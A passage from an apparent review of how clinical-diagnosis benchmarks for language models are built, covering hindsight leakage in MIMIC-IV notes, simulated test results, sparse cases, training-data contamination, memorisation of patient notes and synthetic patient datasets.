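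The gap may come partly or wholly from missing history rather than hindsight. A patient with black stools will often mention them on arrival, and a good doctor will ask. But MIMIC-IV has no admission notes, so the arrival text lacks the history an emergency doctor would have taken. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the 14 and 20 points as upper limits on the effect of hindsight. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. With different wording, one model's gap for discharge histories shrank from 20.7 to 7.1 points. Zhu and colleagues found the gap while exploring the data after several planned tests had failed. They then set their rules before repeating the comparison on 1,091 other patients, where the gaps were 11 and 18 points.

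*MTDiag*, which reuses Hager's cases, now looks too optimistic in describing their histories as "genuinely suitable for diagnostic simulation without leakage" on the grounds that none of them names the disease.

Masking a diagnosis can add a clue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each diagnosis term with a placeholder, the word-counting program's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Deleting the terms did not raise it. Hager's three underscores should reveal less than a special marker like the one in *MMRareBench*, because they also replace names and ages.

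Predictions of death show a similar difference between early and late notes. In Zhu, Gao and colleagues' *ClinicRealm* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.90 from notes written in the first 24 hours and 0.98 from discharge summaries, even though the researchers had deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased". The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Leakage explains only part of the difference, because the two sets of notes cover different patients and a discharge summary contains more evidence.

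Leakage of this kind seems to raise scores more than it changes rankings. Zhu, Li and Mao also tested six models that could order up to eight examinations. The models scored an average of 7.2 points higher with the benchmark summaries than with the arrival texts, and 12.5 points higher with the discharge histories. The rank correlation between scores on summaries and on arrival texts was 0.87, the value expected if one of the 15 pairs of models swaps places.

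### Invented test results

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulators that are given the diagnosis, like SDBench's gatekeeper, invent results that match it too closely. They gave five simulators the patient's history with and without the final diagnosis, then had a program predict the diagnosis from the invented laboratory results. Including the diagnosis improved the predictions by at most 1.4 points. The invented results were less informative than the real ones.

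The rest of the record had more influence. When a patient's result was normal but patients with that disease usually have an abnormal one, a simulator with 32 billion parameters often reported an abnormal result instead. It did this for 61% of such results when given the history and the diagnosis, and for 39% when given only the sex and complaint. In 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually diagnose from laboratory tests, a model was right 4 percentage points more often when the simulator had the fuller record. Zhu and colleagues chose this group after the main test had failed to show an effect, so the finding needs replication. They also tested only open simulators and laboratory results, and biopsy reports, which are free text, leave much more room for hints about the diagnosis.

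### Cases with less information

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 469 written cases and had Llama 3.3 70B diagnose them again. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points without the laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without the symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. The cases come from exam-style questions and a journal's image quiz, whose writers include most details for a reason, so deleting a detail probably lowers accuracy more than it would with a real chart.

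In the Boston records, a word-counting program given only the discharge history predicted the diagnosis correctly in 55.9% of cases, while a program given all the patient's examination results did so in 40.0%. Part of the gap may exist because simple programs can use words more easily than they can interpret results. Another likely reason is that the doctor who wrote the history had already seen the results.

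Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, tested what happens when most of the work-up is missing. They took 67 difficult cases with stomach or bowel symptoms from Chinese case books. For a second version, they kept only the admission record and routine tests of blood, urine and stool. "Coverage" counts a case if any of the suggested diagnoses is right or points in the right direction, while accuracy depends on the one that the model or doctor considers most likely:

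| | Coverage, full case | Coverage, sparse case | Accuracy, full case | Accuracy, sparse case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 38.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.4% | 33.6% | 24.6% | 13.1% |
| 22 gastroenterologists | 29.5% | Not tested | 24.3% | Not tested |

The models, all from 2024, were about half as accurate on the sparse cases but ranked in the same order. Yang and colleagues point out that Claude's coverage on the sparse cases was still higher than the doctors' on the full ones. However, Claude suggested 5.6 diagnoses per full case and the doctors 1.4, which gave Claude an advantage on coverage. Its accuracy on the sparse cases was slightly below the doctors' accuracy on the full ones. Nobody gave the doctors the sparse cases, so it is unknown whether they would have lost as much accuracy. Neither measure rewards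 recognising that the evidence is insufficient and asking for another test.

### Gaps in discharge summaries

Real medical records have gaps even before researchers delete information from them. For Dasula, Desikan and colleagues' *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinical expert checked 50 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries against a list of 46 questions. On average, the summaries contained 79.0% of the information on the list.

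The list covers what the next doctor or nurse needs, including follow-up appointments, reasons for changing medicines and the patient's wishes about end-of-life care, so the missing fifth isn't a fifth of the evidence for the diagnosis. Eight of the 46 questions concern the history and examination, and another eight concern the assessment and hospital course. De-identification had also removed the social history. The figure comes from one expert's reading of 50 summaries from patients who survived, and a second expert might have judged some answers differently.

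Eleven language models answered the same questions and rated the summaries 54.9% to 74.2% complete, so all of them reported more gaps than the expert. On the history and examination questions, their agreement with the expert was close to chance. This agreement was measured with kappa, which can be very low when nearly every answer is "yes", so the result may look worse than it is. Still, builders who use a language model to decide whether a case contains enough history should check a sample by hand. Where the expert answered "unclear", which happened 38 times, two of the best models nearly always chose "yes" or "no", with one favoring "yes" and the other "no".

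### The same facts in other words

Tidy writing could also make a case easier to diagnose. To test this, Zhu, Li and Mao had a language model rewrite the arrival texts as flowing summaries, using the same instructions that had produced the benchmark-style summaries. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points on average, so most of the 14-point gap must come from the extra facts in the benchmark summaries rather than their style.

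A bigger change is to reduce a patient to a list of symptoms. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) argues that rare-disease benchmarks made from such lists inflate performance. For *MIMIC-RD* (2026), researchers searched real MIMIC notes for rare diseases, had four medical students verify them, and found that models did far worse than earlier work had reported. This result fits the argument, but the patients differ from those in the earlier tests, so the format may not be the main reason the models did worse.

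*MTDiag*, released in August 2026, lets researchers change a simulated patient's age or manner of speaking while keeping the illness the same. It divides each record into separate facts, such as a symptom and how long it has lasted. Before the conversation, a language model trained to write like an ordinary chatbot user puts each fact into words, sometimes precisely and sometimes vaguely. During the conversation, a second model only chooses which of these sentences to send, so the simulated patient can't invent a symptom.

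The dataset includes 68,346 MIMIC-IV patients, 415 published cases and a large set of artificial cases. The builders excluded people who arrived by ambulance or in severe pain, because they would be unlikely to consult a chatbot. They included 49,440 patients who went home from the emergency department, a group that most MIMIC benchmarks leave out.

The builders also propose scoring the questions a model asks. In their example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. One model asks about jaw pain and vision and identifies the disease, while another asks about stress and screen time and diagnoses a tension headache. The builders haven't yet compared models on the dataset, so they haven't measured how much wording matters.

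### From exam question to hospital note

Alaa and colleagues made the largest change of form when they matched exam questions to real progress notes. They compared α, a model's accuracy on the notes after a correct exam answer, with its accuracy on all the notes. But "all the notes" includes the ones that follow a correct exam answer. A clearer comparison is with the notes that follow a wrong one. If *m* is the model's accuracy on the exam and *r* its accuracy on the notes, then

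accuracy after a wrong exam answer = (*r* − *m*α) / (1 − *m*)

With the published figures, this gives:

| | After a correct exam answer | After a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | 56% | 39% |
| JSL MedLlama | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 45% | 9% |

The exam result made almost no difference for GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the notes. It made a large difference for PMY MedLlama, even though the 9% could be anywhere from about 5% to 13% because the published figures are rounded. The exam questions therefore helped predict which real cases some models would get right, even though they ranked the models badly.

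### Cases the model may have seen before

If a model remembers the answers to a tenth of the cases from its training and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 64%. Journal cases are especially prone to this contamination because many are free to read online. *MTDiag* says that some of its 415 published cases are probably in the training data of the models people will test.

To use MIMIC-IV, researchers sign an agreement that keeps its notes off the open internet and forbids passing them to a company that would retain them. *MTDiag* therefore used a secure computing centre that retains no data. *ClinicRealm* sent notes to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft cloud service after opting out of human review.

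The rules haven't kept the notes out of every model, though. ClinicalBERT and GatorTron, two older medical language models, were trained on notes from MIMIC-III. Their developers didn't publish which patients they had used, so *ClinicRealm* couldn't remove those patients from its test. DiagGym, one of the simulators that Zhu, Li and Mao examined, was trained on MIMIC-IV and is available for anyone to download.

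Researchers can test for contamination with a completion probe, giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it continues the text word for word. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, ran a similar test on a model they had deliberately trained on 378,035 notes from American family practices. They gave it a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, and had it write a note. In 95.9% of attempts, the generated note included a passage of at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from that patient's real notes. When given only public details such as age and occupation, the model reproduced very little.

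Tests for memorized patient records can overstate how much a model remembers. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the matching text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms that a patient doesn't have. A model can also guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex, so the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients who weren't in it. De-identified MIMIC notes lack the names and dates that triggered recall in this study, but a benchmark often supplies a long stretch of the note itself, which could also trigger recall.

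Training on a note also doesn't guarantee a better score. In *ClinicRealm*, GatorTron, whose training data included MIMIC-III notes, scored 0.88 on predicting deaths from them, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.91 without any training on the task. GatorTron is a much older kind of model, so the comparison can't show how much its earlier exposure to the notes helped.

Researchers can also test a model on cases published after its training ended. The newest SDBench cases are an example, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. This method doesn't work for MIMIC-IV because its discharge summaries were released in January 2023, before the developers of current models finished collecting training data.

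The third option is private data, such as EHRBench's Emory records, on which GPT-5.2 did almost as well as on Boston's. Yang and colleagues excluded nine cases they found online and also tested the models on 170 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o's accuracy was 42.9% on the case books and 21.8% on the journal cases. Memorisation of the journal cases would have produced the opposite pattern, but the journal cases may simply be harder, and the case books could have reached the training data in digital form. These checks make it unlikely that contamination explains most of the high scores, but they can't exclude an effect of a few percentage points.

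### Artificial patients

Researchers could avoid both the privacy rules and the uncertain diagnoses by inventing the patients. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, built 1,268 artificial patients with 5,602 hospital or clinic visits, which anyone may download. They worked backwards from the answer:

1. A language model, Kimi 2.5, reads a public exam question and picks out the diagnoses and findings. A program matches them to standard medical codes.
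2. Another program joins questions into one patient if their ages and sexes are compatible and they share a diagnosis.
3. Kimi writes a profile and a timeline that connect the visits.
4. The diagnoses from the original questions become the reference diagnoses.

One example combines three questions about men in their fifties into a single patient's history. The patient has a perforated appendix, then a diabetic crisis eight months later, then respiratory failure eight months after that.

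Ten physicians each read five of these charts and five real ones from MIMIC-IV and tried to tell them apart. They were right in 53 of 100 judgements, which is no better than guessing. But Park and colleagues had first converted the real charts to the artificial charts' layout, spelled out abbreviations, filled in masked names and removed sections that only one kind of chart had. This was necessary because the layout would have shown which charts were real, but it also cleaned up the real charts. With only five charts of each kind, the test is weak evidence about the other 1,263 patients.

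Park and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial charts don't simulate the missing information, contradictions and charting errors found in real ones, and that cases taken from exam questions may include too few rare or unusual patients. Every finding in the charts also came from an exam question, whose writer had included it so that the question could be answered.

Contamination remains possible. Park and colleagues keep the answers for 268 patients private, but the exam questions behind the cases are public, and a model may recognise a question inside a chart. Kimi 2.5, which helped to build the patients, had the highest score for listing a patient's diagnoses, with a severity-weighted F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for GPT 5.3. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on a subset of 13 patients, but their individual scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.89, so they may have understood the task differently.

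In a further experiment with 100 patients, three models either received the relevant parts of the chart at once or had to search for them in a simulated record system. All three listed the diagnoses better when they searched. GPT 5.3 rose from 0.71 to 0.84, and the weaker Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The models in Hager's study did worse when they had to request information, but their task included deciding which tests a patient needed. In Synthetic Hospital, later notes repeat the diagnoses from earlier visits, so a model that searches the right notes can find many of the answers already written down.
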